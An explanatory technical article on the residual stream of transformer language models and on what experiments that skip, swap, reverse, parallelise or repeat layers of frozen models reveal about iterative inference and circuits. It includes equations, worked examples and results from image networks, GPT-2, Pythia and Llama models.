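# Skipping, repeating and reordering the layers of a trained language model, and what this shows about the residual stream

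## What the residual stream is and how its layers can be rearranged

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. Given a piece of text, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. It processes the text through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2 model and 80 in Llama 2 70B, which share one design but have separate weights. During training the layers run in a fixed order, so layer 6 only ever receives what layer 5 passes on. Yet since the mid-2010s researchers have removed, repeated or reordered the layers of trained networks without retraining them, and many of the altered networks still work.

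These experiments test whether the layers share a representation. If layer 6 can make use of layer 4's output when layer 5 is skipped, the layers must encode information in roughly the same way. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) compare the middle layers to painters on an assembly line, each of whom adds a few strokes to a canvas or passes it along untouched. If one painter is removed, the picture suffers, but the others can carry on. They offer this analogy as a tool for thinking, not a rigorous theory.

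### One vector per token

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of a few hundred to several thousand numbers. The model then keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) bases its account of the architecture on this description, which it takes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

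A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: at each position it computes a weighted mix of the vectors there and at earlier positions. The feed-forward network, or MLP, then works on each position separately. A normalisation step rescales the input of each part to a standard size. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream that enters layer $i$, at all positions together. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set out the layer in equations equivalent to these:

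$$a_i = \text{Attention}_i(\text{Norm}(x_i))$$
$$m_i = \text{MLP}_i(\text{Norm}(x_i + a_i))$$
$$x_{i+1} = x_i + a_i + m_i$$

The sum $a_i + m_i$ is the layer's update, $f_i(x_i)$, and the whole layer shrinks to one line:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + f_i(x_i)$$

Engineers call this design pre-norm because it normalises the input to each part without rescaling the stream itself. The original transformer of 2017 normalised after the addition, so every layer also rescaled what earlier layers had written. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, consider pre-norm the more clearly iterative of the two designs. It is also by far the more common in recent models. The one-line equation also covers the variations used in Pythia and Gemma 2. Pythia models run attention and the MLP at the same time, so the MLP's output does not depend on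 the attention output of the same layer. Gemma 2 normalises the output of each part as well as the input.

Let $x_1$ be the embedding and $L$ the number of layers. Substituting the equation into itself gives

$$x_{L+1} = x_1 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_L(x_L)$$

The final state is the sum of the embedding and every update. A last normalisation and a matrix called the unembedding, $W_U$, turn that state into a score (a logit) for each vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) treats the last normalisation as multiplication by a scale $s$, which splits each score into separate contributions from the embedding and each update. This split is exact, but $s$ depends on the full sum, so removing one update also changes the size of all the other contributions.

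### Why the order still matters

An ordinary sum comes out the same in any order. This one does not, because each term depends on all the terms before it. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, wrote out the three-layer case for image networks, which use the same recurrence:

$$x_4 = x_1 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_1 + f_1(x_1)) + f_3(x_1 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_1 + f_1(x_1)))$$

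Remove layer 2 and two things happen. Its own term disappears, and layer 3 computes its update from a different input:

$$x_4' = x_1 + f_1(x_1) + f_3(x_1 + f_1(x_1))$$

How much damage follows depends on both the size of the missing term and the sensitivity of $f_3$ to its absence. Csordás and colleagues measure the sensitivity directly. They run a prompt through the intact model, run it again with one layer skipped, and compare the updates of each later layer $l$:

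$$\frac{\lVert f_l(x_l) - f_l(\bar{x}_l) \rVert}{\lVert f_l(x_l) \rVert}$$

Here $\bar{x}_l$ is the stream after the skip. A value of 0 means that layer $l$ adds exactly what it would have added without the skip, and a value of 1 means that the change in what it adds is as large as the original update. They report the maximum over positions and prompts, not a typical value, because some layers may matter only in rare cases.

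A three-layer network without a residual stream computes $f_3(f_2(f_1(x)))$, so removing any layer cuts the only route from input to output. Veit and colleagues trained networks with and without residual streams on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Deleting any single layer from a 15-layer VGG network, which has no residual stream, reduced its accuracy to chance. In a 110-layer residual network, most single deletions made no noticeable difference. They attribute this to the number of routes through a residual network. Data can pass through or around each of $n$ layers, which gives $2^n$ routes, and deleting one layer leaves half of them. This explains why some routes survive, but not why the network still performs well, since a layer on a remaining route still receives input that it never received in training.

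### The interventions

All of the interventions below act on a frozen model, meaning a trained model whose weights stay as they are. Each amounts to a different layer sequence, the list of layer numbers that actually run. For a model with six layers, the sequences look like this:

| Intervention | Layer sequence | Difference from the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1-2-3-4-5-6 | |
| Skip | 1-2-4-5-6 | Layer 3 adds nothing |
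| Swap | 1-2-4-3-5-6 | Two neighbours trade places |
| Reversal | 1-5-4-3-2-6 | The middle runs backwards |
| Random order | 1-4-2-5-3-6 | One shuffle of the middle out of many |
| Parallel execution | 1-(2, 3, 4, 5)-6 | The middle layers share one input |
| Middle repeat | 1-3-3-3-3-6 | Copies of a centre layer replace the middle |
| Block repetition | 1-2-3-4-3-4-5-6 | Layers 3 and 4 run twice |

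A skip, also called deletion or zero ablation, sets $x_4 = x_3$, so the stream passes layer 3 unchanged. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) chose skips over mean ablation, which replaces a layer's update with its average, so that they could compare skips with swaps. They match each swap, such as 1-2-4-3-5-6, with a skip, here 1-2-4-5-6. The only difference between the two runs is that the swap applies layer 3 after layer 4, while the skip leaves it out.

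The reversed, shuffled and parallel versions in the table follow Sun and colleagues, who hold the first and last few layers in place and alter a span around the centre. For random order they average the results of ten shuffles. In parallel execution every layer in the span receives the same stream $x$, and the next layer receives the average of their outputs. Each output is $x$ plus an update, so for $M$ layers the average is

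$$x + \frac{1}{M}\sum_i f_i(x)$$

When four layers run in parallel, their outputs are averaged, so each layer's update is added to the residual stream at a quarter of its strength. A looped variant feeds this average back through the same layers a fixed number of times.

Middle repeat and block repetition both run layers more than once. Middle repeat drops layers 2, 4 and 5 and keeps the sequence at six steps, while block repetition keeps every layer and makes the sequence longer. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) specify a block repetition by its first layer $s$, the layer $e$ that follows the block, and the number of passes $R$. The model then runs $L + (R-1)(e-s)$ layers, counting repeats. In the example, $s=3$, $e=5$ and $R=2$, so the model runs eight layers.

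Sun and colleagues' main results for BERT need caution because the model had a chance to adapt to its new layer sequence. BERT is an older model that produces representations of text instead of continuing it, and the standard procedure they used to test it includes some further training. They also report a version in which only an added output layer could adapt. They kept the weights of Llama 2 fixed in their main experiments, and trained it further only in a side test of skipping on science questions.

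### Measuring the damage

KL divergence compares the altered model's probabilities with the intact model's. With $P(v)$ for the probability that the intact model gives to token $v$, and $Q(v)$ for the altered model's,

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and has no upper limit. Suppose the intact model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the altered model gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The divergence is about 0.33 (with natural logarithms), but both models still rank the same token first. The change therefore doesn't affect top-1 agreement, which is the share of positions at which the two models have the same top-ranked token. Lad and colleagues call this share relative accuracy, which is slightly misleading because the altered model can agree with the intact one on a wrong token.

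Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the token that actually comes next. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to that token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to an even choice among ten tokens. Sun and colleagues use it for LAMBADA, a word-prediction test that requires a long stretch of context.

For other benchmarks raw scores are hard to compare, since guessing earns 25% on a four-way multiple-choice test and nothing on a set of maths problems with open answers. Sun and colleagues therefore rescale the Llama 2 scores:

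$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{altered model} - \text{guessing}}{\text{intact model} - \text{guessing}}$$

If guessing scores 25%, the intact model 65% and the altered model 45%, the rescaled score is 0.5. They report the median over their benchmarks, including science exams (ARC), common sense (HellaSwag) and maths word problems (GSM8K). A median can hide a collapse on any one benchmark, so the individual curves matter as much as the summary. For BERT they report averages without rescaling, so the two models' curves are not on the same scale.

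### Iterative inference and circuits

This research draws on two hypotheses about what layers do. One is iterative inference, the idea that successive layers refine one estimate instead of each computing something new. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed it for image networks in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, partly because counting paths did not explain why the remaining layers still worked well when others were removed. In their account, the first layer in a run makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and the rest improve it without changing what each number in the vector stands for. Each layer's value for a feature should then equal the final value on average, with a spread that shrinks from layer to layer. In a 50-layer image network with four such runs, the average error was close to zero in three runs, and the spread shrank in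 all four.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave the idea a sharper form. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss, the quantity that training minimises. If the updates are small, then

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{L+1}) \approx \mathcal{L}(x_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L} f_j(x_j) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_j}$$

A layer's update tends to lower the loss when it points against the loss gradient, so training pushes each layer to take a small step in that direction. In experiments on image networks, the updates did point that way, most strongly in the later layers. Belrose and colleagues extend this view to language models, where the layers refine a prediction of the next token. One way to read that prediction partway through the model is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to an intermediate state.

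Under the circuit hypothesis, particular components have specialised functions, and some of them must run in sequence. The standard example is the induction head. Suppose "Marie Curie" appears early in a text and "Marie" appears again later. An attention head in an early layer marks each token with the token before it, so "Curie" is marked with "Marie". At the second "Marie", a head in a later layer attends to the token with that mark and predicts "Curie" as the next token. If the later-layer head runs first, the marks it needs do not exist yet.

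The two hypotheses differ mainly in which inputs should suffer when a layer is skipped. If layers refine one estimate, skipping one should do a little harm on every input, and later layers should partly compensate. If layers form circuits, skipping one should do a lot of harm on inputs that need the missing step and almost none on the rest. Both patterns can produce the same small average harm. Swapping neighbouring layers is an even weaker test. Under iterative inference, a swap should do almost no harm, since two small corrections have about the same effect in either order. Under the circuit hypothesis, it should do harm only where one neighbour depends on the other. Csordás and colleagues found interacting layers in Llama 3.1 70B that were not close together, and swapping neighbours leaves such pairs in order.

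Longer rearrangements should disrupt circuits more. Reversal puts every dependent pair inside the span in the wrong order, whereas a random shuffle leaves any given pair in order half the time, so if layers form circuits, reversal should do more damage. Iterative inference predicts a gradual decline under both. In parallel execution, no layer in the span receives another's update, so a two-step circuit inside it cannot work. Arithmetic and other tasks with steps that build on each other should fail first. Independent corrections to a single estimate would survive, but averaging would weaken them.

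Middle repeat mostly tests an extreme version of iterative inference, in which the layers are interchangeable and copies of the centre layer could replace its neighbours with little loss of performance. Performance should collapse if the layers form circuits, because the work of the replaced layers goes undone, but it should also collapse under a milder iterative view in which each layer corrects a different kind of error. Block repetition is a fairer test of refinement because it removes no layers. If the layers refine an estimate, a second pass should leave it as good as before or better. If they form circuits, repetition should help only when the block happens to contain a complete operation worth doing twice, and it could do harm because the block now receives a stream that already includes its own updates. Repeating refinement steps can also cause problems. When Jastrzębski and colleagues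 trained image networks with naively shared layers, the size of the representations exploded.

The hypotheses can both be partly true. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) describe them as non-competing in *Is One Layer Enough?*, a study of transformers for tabular data. The stream can also serve both purposes at once, since deeper components probably use the prediction that builds up in it, as *Gears Level Mental Models of Transformer Interpretability* points out. The balance may also shift with depth. In some of the image networks that Jastrzębski and colleagues studied, the first layers changed the representation drastically and removing them was catastrophic, while later layers made small refinements. Csordás and colleagues report a similar division in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly from ten GSM8K problems. Updates in the second half of the model depended little on one another but still mattered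 for the output. In the same experiments, they also found a sparse set of layer pairs with strong direct effects across token positions, the pattern that induction heads would leave.

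## Why removing, swapping and repeating layers cause different amounts of error

Skipping a layer removes its whole update from the residual stream. Swapping two layers keeps both updates and changes only each layer's input, which is the main reason to expect a swap to do less harm. A short calculation gives the size of the difference.

### The error from one pair of layers

Take two neighbouring layers, $a$ and then $b$, and let $x$ be the stream that enters $a$. The intact model computes

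$$y = x + f_a(x) + f_b(x + f_a(x))$$

If $a$'s update is small, a first-order expansion approximates what $b$ adds:

$$f_b(x + f_a(x)) \approx f_b(x) + J_b f_a(x)$$

Here $J_b$ is the Jacobian of $f_b$ at $x$, the matrix of derivatives that converts a small change in $b$'s input into the resulting change in its update. The term $J_b f_a$ is therefore the part of $b$'s update that depends on $a$ having run first. With $f_a$ and $f_b$ short for the updates computed at $x$, the normal output is

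$$y \approx x + f_a + f_b + J_b f_a$$

*Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) uses this kind of expansion to derive the errors from reordering the two parts of a single layer, attention ($a$) and the MLP ($b$), and from running them in parallel. The version below follows the same steps for whole layers and also covers skips and repeats, but it does not come from a published source.

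Skipping $b$ loses its whole update, $f_b + J_b f_a$. Skipping $a$ loses $f_a$ and also $J_b f_a$, because $b$ no longer has $a$'s output to respond to. A swap gives $x + f_a + f_b + J_a f_b$, so both updates survive and the error is only

$$J_b f_a - J_a f_b$$

This difference is zero when the layers commute, meaning their order doesn't matter. Parallel execution omits $J_b f_a$ if the model adds the two updates at full strength. The averaged version that Sun and colleagues used also halves both updates, which makes it more like a skip than a swap. Running $b$ a second time adds roughly one more update from $b$, slightly altered because its input now includes its own output.

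For example, suppose the stream holds two numbers and starts at $x = (1, 1)$. Layer $a$ adds a tenth of the second number to the first, so $f_a(x) = (0.1x_2, 0)$. Layer $b$ adds a tenth of the first number to the second, so $f_b(x) = (0, 0.1x_1)$.

| Intervention | Sequence | Missing or extra terms | Output | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | a-b | | (1.1, 1.11) | 0 |
| Skip $b$ | a | $f_b + J_b f_a$ | (1.1, 1) | 0.11 |
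| Skip $a$ | b | $f_a + J_b f_a$ | (1, 1.1) | 0.10 |
| Swap | b-a | $J_b f_a - J_a f_b$ | (1.11, 1.1) | 0.014 |
| Parallel, added | (a, b) | $J_b f_a$ | (1.1, 1.1) | 0.01 |
| Parallel, averaged | (a, b) | $\frac{1}{2}(f_a + f_b) + J_b f_a$ | (1.05, 1.05) | 0.078 |
| Repeat $b$ | a-b-b | $f_b + J_b f_a + J_b f_b$ | (1.1, 1.22) | 0.11 |

If both layers add a twentieth instead of a tenth, the error from skipping $b$ falls by about half, to 0.053, while the swap error falls to a quarter, 0.0035. *I Dropped a Neural Net* (Park, 2026) also puts the swap error on the order of the product of the two updates' sizes. Park was solving a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, which had scattered the weight matrices of a small residual network with 48 blocks. After matching the matrices into blocks, Park sorted the blocks by the size of their updates, then swapped neighbours whenever this brought the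 output closer to the network's recorded predictions. This worked because each misplaced pair left a detectable error, even though the blocks nearly commuted. After 122 swaps, the order was exactly right.

### When a swap costs as much as a skip

Park's rule assumes that a layer with a small update also has a small Jacobian, which need not be true. Suppose that $b$ adds 0.1 to the second number only when the first is above 1.05. In the normal order, $a$ raises the first number to 1.1 and $b$ adds its 0.1. If $b$ runs first, it reads a 1 and adds nothing. The swap causes an error of 0.1, the same as skipping $b$. An induction head has a similar problem when it runs before the layer that writes the marks it needs.

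Mudarisov and colleagues tested whether this kind of dependence predicts damage inside a layer. For each layer, they measured how much the MLP's output changed when it read the stream from before attention instead of after it. They then ran attention and the MLP in parallel in selected layers. In GPT-2-large, this raised the loss by 0.02 when applied to the 18 least sensitive layers, and by 0.29 when applied to just four of the most sensitive. In Mistral 7B, it raised the loss by 0.009 for eight insensitive layers and by 0.71 for four sensitive ones. So the interaction between $a$ and $b$ varies greatly from layer to layer, and an average over layers can obscure the few where order is essential.

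Their measure uses the actual change in the MLP's output, so it doesn't test the linear approximation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) tests it by shifting a layer's input by a fraction of the preceding update and comparing the layer's actual response with the one its Jacobian predicts. For shifts of less than a tenth of the update, the error was consistently around 5%. However, a skip or a swap removes the whole preceding update, and the test only covered shifts of up to half of it. The expansion is therefore a good guide to why the interventions differ, but it can't be relied on to give accurate errors for a real model.

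The advantage of reordering over skipping also shrinks as the span gets longer. For a run of several layers, the expansion to the same order is

$$y \approx x + \sum_i f_i + \sum_{i<j} J_j f_i$$

Each pair of layers that changes its relative order adds its own swap error. Reversing 10 layers reverses 45 pairs, and reversing 20 layers reverses 190. If every pair added an error of 0.014, as in the example, and all the errors pointed the same way, reversing 10 layers would produce an error of 0.63, compared with 1.1 for skipping them at 0.11 each. For 20 layers, reversing would produce an error of about 2.7 and skipping 2.2. Real errors partly cancel, and the expansion is no longer reliable at these sizes, but the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of layers. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) found that running consecutive layers in parallel pairs raised perplexity only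 a little, but that groups of three did less well. This may be partly because a group of three loses three interactions, while a pair loses only one.

### How an error travels to the output

The errors above are those at the exit of the altered layers. Call such an error $e$. The next layer, $c$, receives $x_c + e$ and adds approximately $f_c(x_c) + J_c e$, so the error that leaves it is

$$e + J_c e = (I + J_c)\,e$$

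where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Each later layer multiplies the error by another factor of this form. The $I$ carries the original error forward intact, since the stream has no mechanism that erases it automatically. The Jacobian adds the layer's reaction, which can enlarge the error or reduce it. In the example, skipping $b$ leaves an error of 0.11 in the second number. A later layer that adds half of the second number to itself raises the error to 0.165, and one that subtracts half lowers it to 0.055.

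This also separates two kinds of compensation. A later layer may reduce an error, as in the second case. Or $b$ may routinely cancel part of what $a$ writes, so that $J_b f_a$ points against $f_a$. Skipping $a$ then causes an error smaller than $a$'s update, because it removes both the part that $b$ would cancel and the cancellation. Swapping the two layers is worse in this respect, because $a$ still writes that part, but only after $b$ has run.

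The sensitivity that Csordás and colleagues measure after a skip is, to first order, the size of $J_l e$ relative to the later layer's normal update. It captures how much that layer's update changes, but leaves out the error that the residual stream carries forward unchanged. That error still reaches the unembedding, where its effect depends on its direction. The last normalisation removes most of a change that only lengthens or shortens the final vector, but a much smaller change in another direction can alter the top-ranked token if the top two candidates had nearly equal scores.

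### Norm growth and the size of later updates

The length, or norm, of the stream affects all of these quantities. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) writes the normalisation at the entrance to each part of a layer as

$$\text{Norm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{\Pi x}{\lVert \Pi x \rVert}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the vector and $\Pi$ subtracts their mean. The layer therefore reads a vector of length $\sqrt{d}$, however long the stream has become. Only the stream's direction gets through. If the stream has norm 10, an update of norm 1 at right angles to it turns it by 5.7 degrees. If the stream has norm 100, the same update turns it by 0.57 degrees, so the next layer reads an input that has changed about a tenth as much. A longer stream thus makes $J_b f_a$ smaller, even if neither layer's weights change.

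Mudarisov and colleagues provide evidence that the residual stream's direction matters more than its length. They split each MLP output into a part parallel to the stream, which changes the stream's length, and a perpendicular part, which changes its direction. Across models from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B, keeping only the perpendicular part raised the loss by between 0.07 and 1.72, while keeping only the parallel part raised it by between 7.19 and 12.96, nearly as much as removing the MLP outputs.

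Under pre-norm the stream tends to grow. Its squared length after an update is

$$\lVert x + f \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 + 2\langle x, f \rangle + \lVert f \rVert^2$$

The last term is always positive, so the stream gets longer unless the update points against the stream enough for the middle term to outweigh the last. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works out the simplest case, independent updates of length 1. After $L$ updates, the stream's norm is about $\sqrt{L}$. After 100, the next update is only about a tenth as long as the stream, and a layer would need an output about ten times as large to overwrite it.

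Measured growth is often faster than that. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found an average increase of about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL, or roughly a factor of eight over its 48 layers. They favour the explanation that features already in the stream are hard to cancel but easy to outweigh with slightly larger ones. In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), standard models reached norms up to 120 times those of models designed to limit growth. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the mean norm in Llama 3.2 1B rises from 9.26 to 941.86 "at layer 31". The model has only 16 layers, so the numbering may count attention and MLP outputs separately, and the figure is best treated with caution.

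Later updates become smaller relative to the stream only if they grow more slowly than it does. If every update were also 4.5% larger than the one before, the ratio of update to stream would stay the same. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B the updates stayed at a fairly steady fraction of the stream's norm through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. They point to weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, which discourages later layers from growing their outputs to match the stream. A layer also can't adjust to an unusually large or small stream norm at a particular token, because normalisation removes that information from the layer's input.

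For most of the second half of such a model, the expansion predicts that skipping layers causes modest errors relative to the residual stream, and that swapping them causes even smaller ones. But Csordás and colleagues found these layers about as important for the model's predictions as earlier ones.

### Deleting and shuffling blocks in image networks

Image networks provided the first systematic evidence for these effects. Veit and colleagues' 110-layer network contained 54 residual blocks, each of which adds an update as a transformer layer does. They trained it without dropping blocks, so it was not trained to tolerate deletions. Removing a block had no visible effect, except for the few blocks that lower the image's resolution. A 200-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, behaved similarly.

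When Veit and colleagues deleted several blocks at random, the error rate rose smoothly, reaching around 20% after ten deletions, compared with about 6% for an intact network of this size. They call the loss up to that point slight, although the error rate had roughly tripled, and the loss after 20 deletions severe. They also swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks, including non-adjacent ones, and measured the disorder by Kendall's rank correlation, which depends on how many pairs have changed their relative order. The error again rose smoothly. We would expect this from the expansion, because the number of reversed pairs also determines how many swap errors the network accumulates.

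Their explanation counts paths, which in this network go through 27 of the 54 blocks on average. More than 95% go through between 19 and 35. Deletions destroy long paths first. After $m$ deletions from $n$ blocks, the share of paths of length $k$ that survive is

$$\binom{n-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Removing ten of the network's 54 blocks leaves about 34% of paths of length 5 but only 1.5% of those of length 17. Veit and colleagues argue that the network depends mainly on short paths, based on the gradients that reach the first layer during training. The gradient along a single path shrank roughly exponentially with the path's length, and nearly all of the total gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. When they retrained the network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each training batch, its error rate was 5.96%, against 6.10% for normal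 training, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Ensembles or successive estimates

Veit and colleagues conclude from this that residual networks behave like ensembles of shallow networks, though they write that these are "not strict ensembles". The paths in a residual network do not make separate predictions that are then averaged or put to a vote, as the models in an ordinary ensemble do. Block 3 receives the sum of everything before it, and since it is not linear, its response to that sum is not the sum of its responses to the parts. Only the linear approximation splits into paths. Multiplying out $(I + J_n)\cdots(I + J_1)$ gives exactly $2^n$ terms, one for each path. This product determines how gradients flow, so counting paths describes the gradient experiments better than it describes the outputs.

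Any sum of many small updates loses accuracy gradually as updates are removed, so a smooth decline does not establish that a residual network is an ensemble, although "Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" treats it as a sign of one. Accuracy also has no simple relationship to the number of paths through the network. Deleting ten layers divides the number of paths by 1,024, yet the network still classifies about 80% of images correctly. The paper gives the factor as about a million, which would take 20 deletions.

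Abdi and Nahavandi (2016) offered further support for the ensemble reading in *Multi-Residual Networks*. They built shallow networks in which each block adds several updates computed from the same input, much like parallel execution. With the same number of parameters, a 14-layer version had an error rate of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, close to the 6.37% and 6.61% of two 110-layer networks. An 8-layer version did worse, at 7.37%. These results show that training can find a good shallow network for the task, but not that the deep network works as a collection of shallow ones.

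Greff and colleagues instead propose that deleting a block only gives the next block a rougher estimate of the kind it normally receives. They acknowledge that a network could still learn to depend on a particular order of refinements. In their test on 5,000 images, the average error was close to zero for every group of blocks except the last, which underestimated its features. The shrinking spread they report is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a sum of unrelated random updates gets closer to its final value as fewer updates remain.

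Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the size of updates directly and found limits to the small-update argument. In the two networks where deleting the first blocks was catastrophic, those blocks wrote updates up to twice as long as the stream they received. In the original 110-layer design and a wider variant, early updates were less extreme and deletions less harmful. There is moderate evidence that later blocks refine a prediction. The last block's update had a cosine of only about −0.1 with the loss gradient, where −1 would mean a step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, so most of the update pointed in other directions.

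They also ran the last block of the 110-layer network 20 extra times. Without adjustment the activations exploded, as one might expect when each pass adds roughly another whole update. After they scaled down the block's output, training loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.001, but test loss rose. Test accuracy still improved because the network classified more of the borderline images correctly. There were about 51 of these per run, and the share it got right rose from 43% to 53%, or about five more images in a test set of 10,000.

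## What happens when layers are removed

### Skipping a single layer

Veit and colleagues' image networks lost little accuracy when one block was missing, and removing a single layer from a transformer usually does little harm too. In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) trained RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, on separate language tasks and then skipped layers without further training. In many cases, skipping one layer made little or no difference to the score. The main exception was the first layer, whose removal greatly lowered scores on several tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical and rating how similar two sentences are.

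Models like these classify text, so most of the computation they need may happen before the top layers. Phang and colleagues tested this by connecting intermediate layers directly to the classifier, skipping every layer above. A RoBERTa model trained on Yelp reviews scored 95.5 without its top four layers and 96.1 with them. ELECTRA, another encoder they tested, did extremely poorly when almost any number of its top layers were skipped. ELECTRA was originally trained to detect replaced words, a yes-or-no decision, while RoBERTa was trained to fill in missing words from a large vocabulary. The researchers suspect that this difference explains the result, but they did not test it. ELECTRA also has a residual stream, so having one doesn't guarantee that a model will still work well with layers removed.

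Models that predict the next token show the same pattern as RoBERTa. In a 2023 experiment on Pythia 6.9B, only the first of the 32 layers was crucial. Skipping any other layer barely raised perplexity.

Lad and colleagues ran the test on four GPT-2 models, with 12 to 48 layers, and four Pythia models, with 24 or 32. They skipped each layer in turn and compared the altered model's predictions with the intact model's on one million tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. They report in the abstract that models keep 72–95% of their top-1 predictions when a layer is skipped or neighbouring layers are swapped, but they don't specify there which models the range covers. In the paper's 2025 revision, they also study Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, but the main skip and swap results come from GPT-2 and Pythia. Both interventions were catastrophic at the first layer in every model,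 so the range can't include that layer and most plausibly describes the middle layers of the eight GPT-2 and Pythia models. At 72%, the altered model's top prediction differs from the intact model's at more than one position in four.

### Why the first and last layers matter more

Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, converting a raw token vector into the form the rest of the model uses. They describe the layer's output as a function of the current token alone. This is exactly right for the MLP in Pythia's first layer, which runs in parallel with attention, so its only input is the embedding. The description is only roughly right for GPT-2, because attention mixes in information from other positions before the first MLP runs.

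If the first layer is removed, layer 2 receives the bare embedding, which it never received in training. Layer 3 receives the same embedding plus whatever layer 2 computed from it, and the problem continues through the later layers. The resulting predictions had very high entropy, meaning that the model spread its probability over many tokens instead of repeating one token. This fits the view that the later layers no longer have usable information about which token they are processing.

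A layer's position in the stack explains part of the difference. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, point out that removing an early layer changes the input to every layer above it, while removing a late one affects only a few. But this predicts that importance declines gradually with depth, and the second layer of Pythia 6.9B is already safe to skip. Explaining the sharp break after the first layer requires something like the extended embedding.

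Removing the last layer does a lot of damage, even though no later layers depend on its output. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) removed it from Llama 2 7B, and perplexity rose from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only its attention gave 7.65, and removing only its MLP gave 12.35. They conclude that the final MLP works as part of the unembedding, which would mean that no other layer does the same job and no later layer could make up for its absence.

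### Removing a run of middle layers

Skipping several layers in a row tests whether a layer can still use output from much earlier in the stack. Sun and colleagues removed spans of different lengths from the centre of Llama 2 7B and found that the median benchmark score fell gradually as the span grew. They repeated the test on the 13B and 70B models, which have 40 and 80 layers. When they plotted the scores against the percentage of layers skipped, all three models followed similar curves. A larger model can therefore lose more layers for the same drop in score, but not a much larger share of its layers. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2 7B. Pythia 6.9B was less robust, although it had tolerated single skips well, so the effect of a short skip may not predict the effect of a long one.

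The limit also depends on the task. In Phang and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa models, skipping more than two consecutive middle layers badly hurt performance on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Performance on a test of whether a film review is positive fell less until three or four layers were skipped.

These experiments chose layers by position. Men and colleagues instead chose the layers that change the residual stream least. Their measure, Block Influence, compares the stream before and after layer $i$:

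$$\text{BI}_i = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_{i,t} \cdot x_{i+1,t}}{\lVert x_{i,t} \rVert \, \lVert x_{i+1,t} \rVert}\right]$$

Here $x_{i,t}$ is the stream that enters layer $i$ at position $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over positions and a sample of texts. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so a layer that leaves the stream's direction unchanged scores 0. An update of length 1 at right angles to a stream of length 10 gives a score of about 0.005. The method runs the intact model on sample texts from books, ranks the layers by score and deletes those with the lowest scores, without any training. After losing nine of its 32 layers, Llama 2 7B scored 43.96 on MMLU, a set of four-way multiple-choice exam questions, compared with 45.39 for the intact model.

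Block Influence measures the size of the missing update, but not how sensitive the later layers are to its absence. The score also falls as the norm of the stream grows. At a norm of 100, the same update would score about 0.00005. Part of the apparent redundancy of deep layers therefore comes from norm growth. Still, single-layer scores rose and fell with the perplexity that Men and colleagues measured after each deletion, and Block Influence did better than the alternatives they tried, such as ranking layers by depth.

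Attention may account for some of the rest. Many attention heads direct much of their attention to the marker at the start of the text, which carries little information about the content. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that these heads are concentrated in deeper layers and that removing the ones with the highest scores for this pattern left results close to normal.

More recent work casts doubt on whether a model has one fixed set of redundant layers. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues, in which substantially different layers of Llama and Qwen models looked redundant depending on the objective used to find them. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), choosing layers by a task-specific ranking worked about as well as choosing them by cosine similarity when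 a quarter of Llama 3 8B was removed, followed by some retraining. When half was removed, the task-specific ranking was consistently better.

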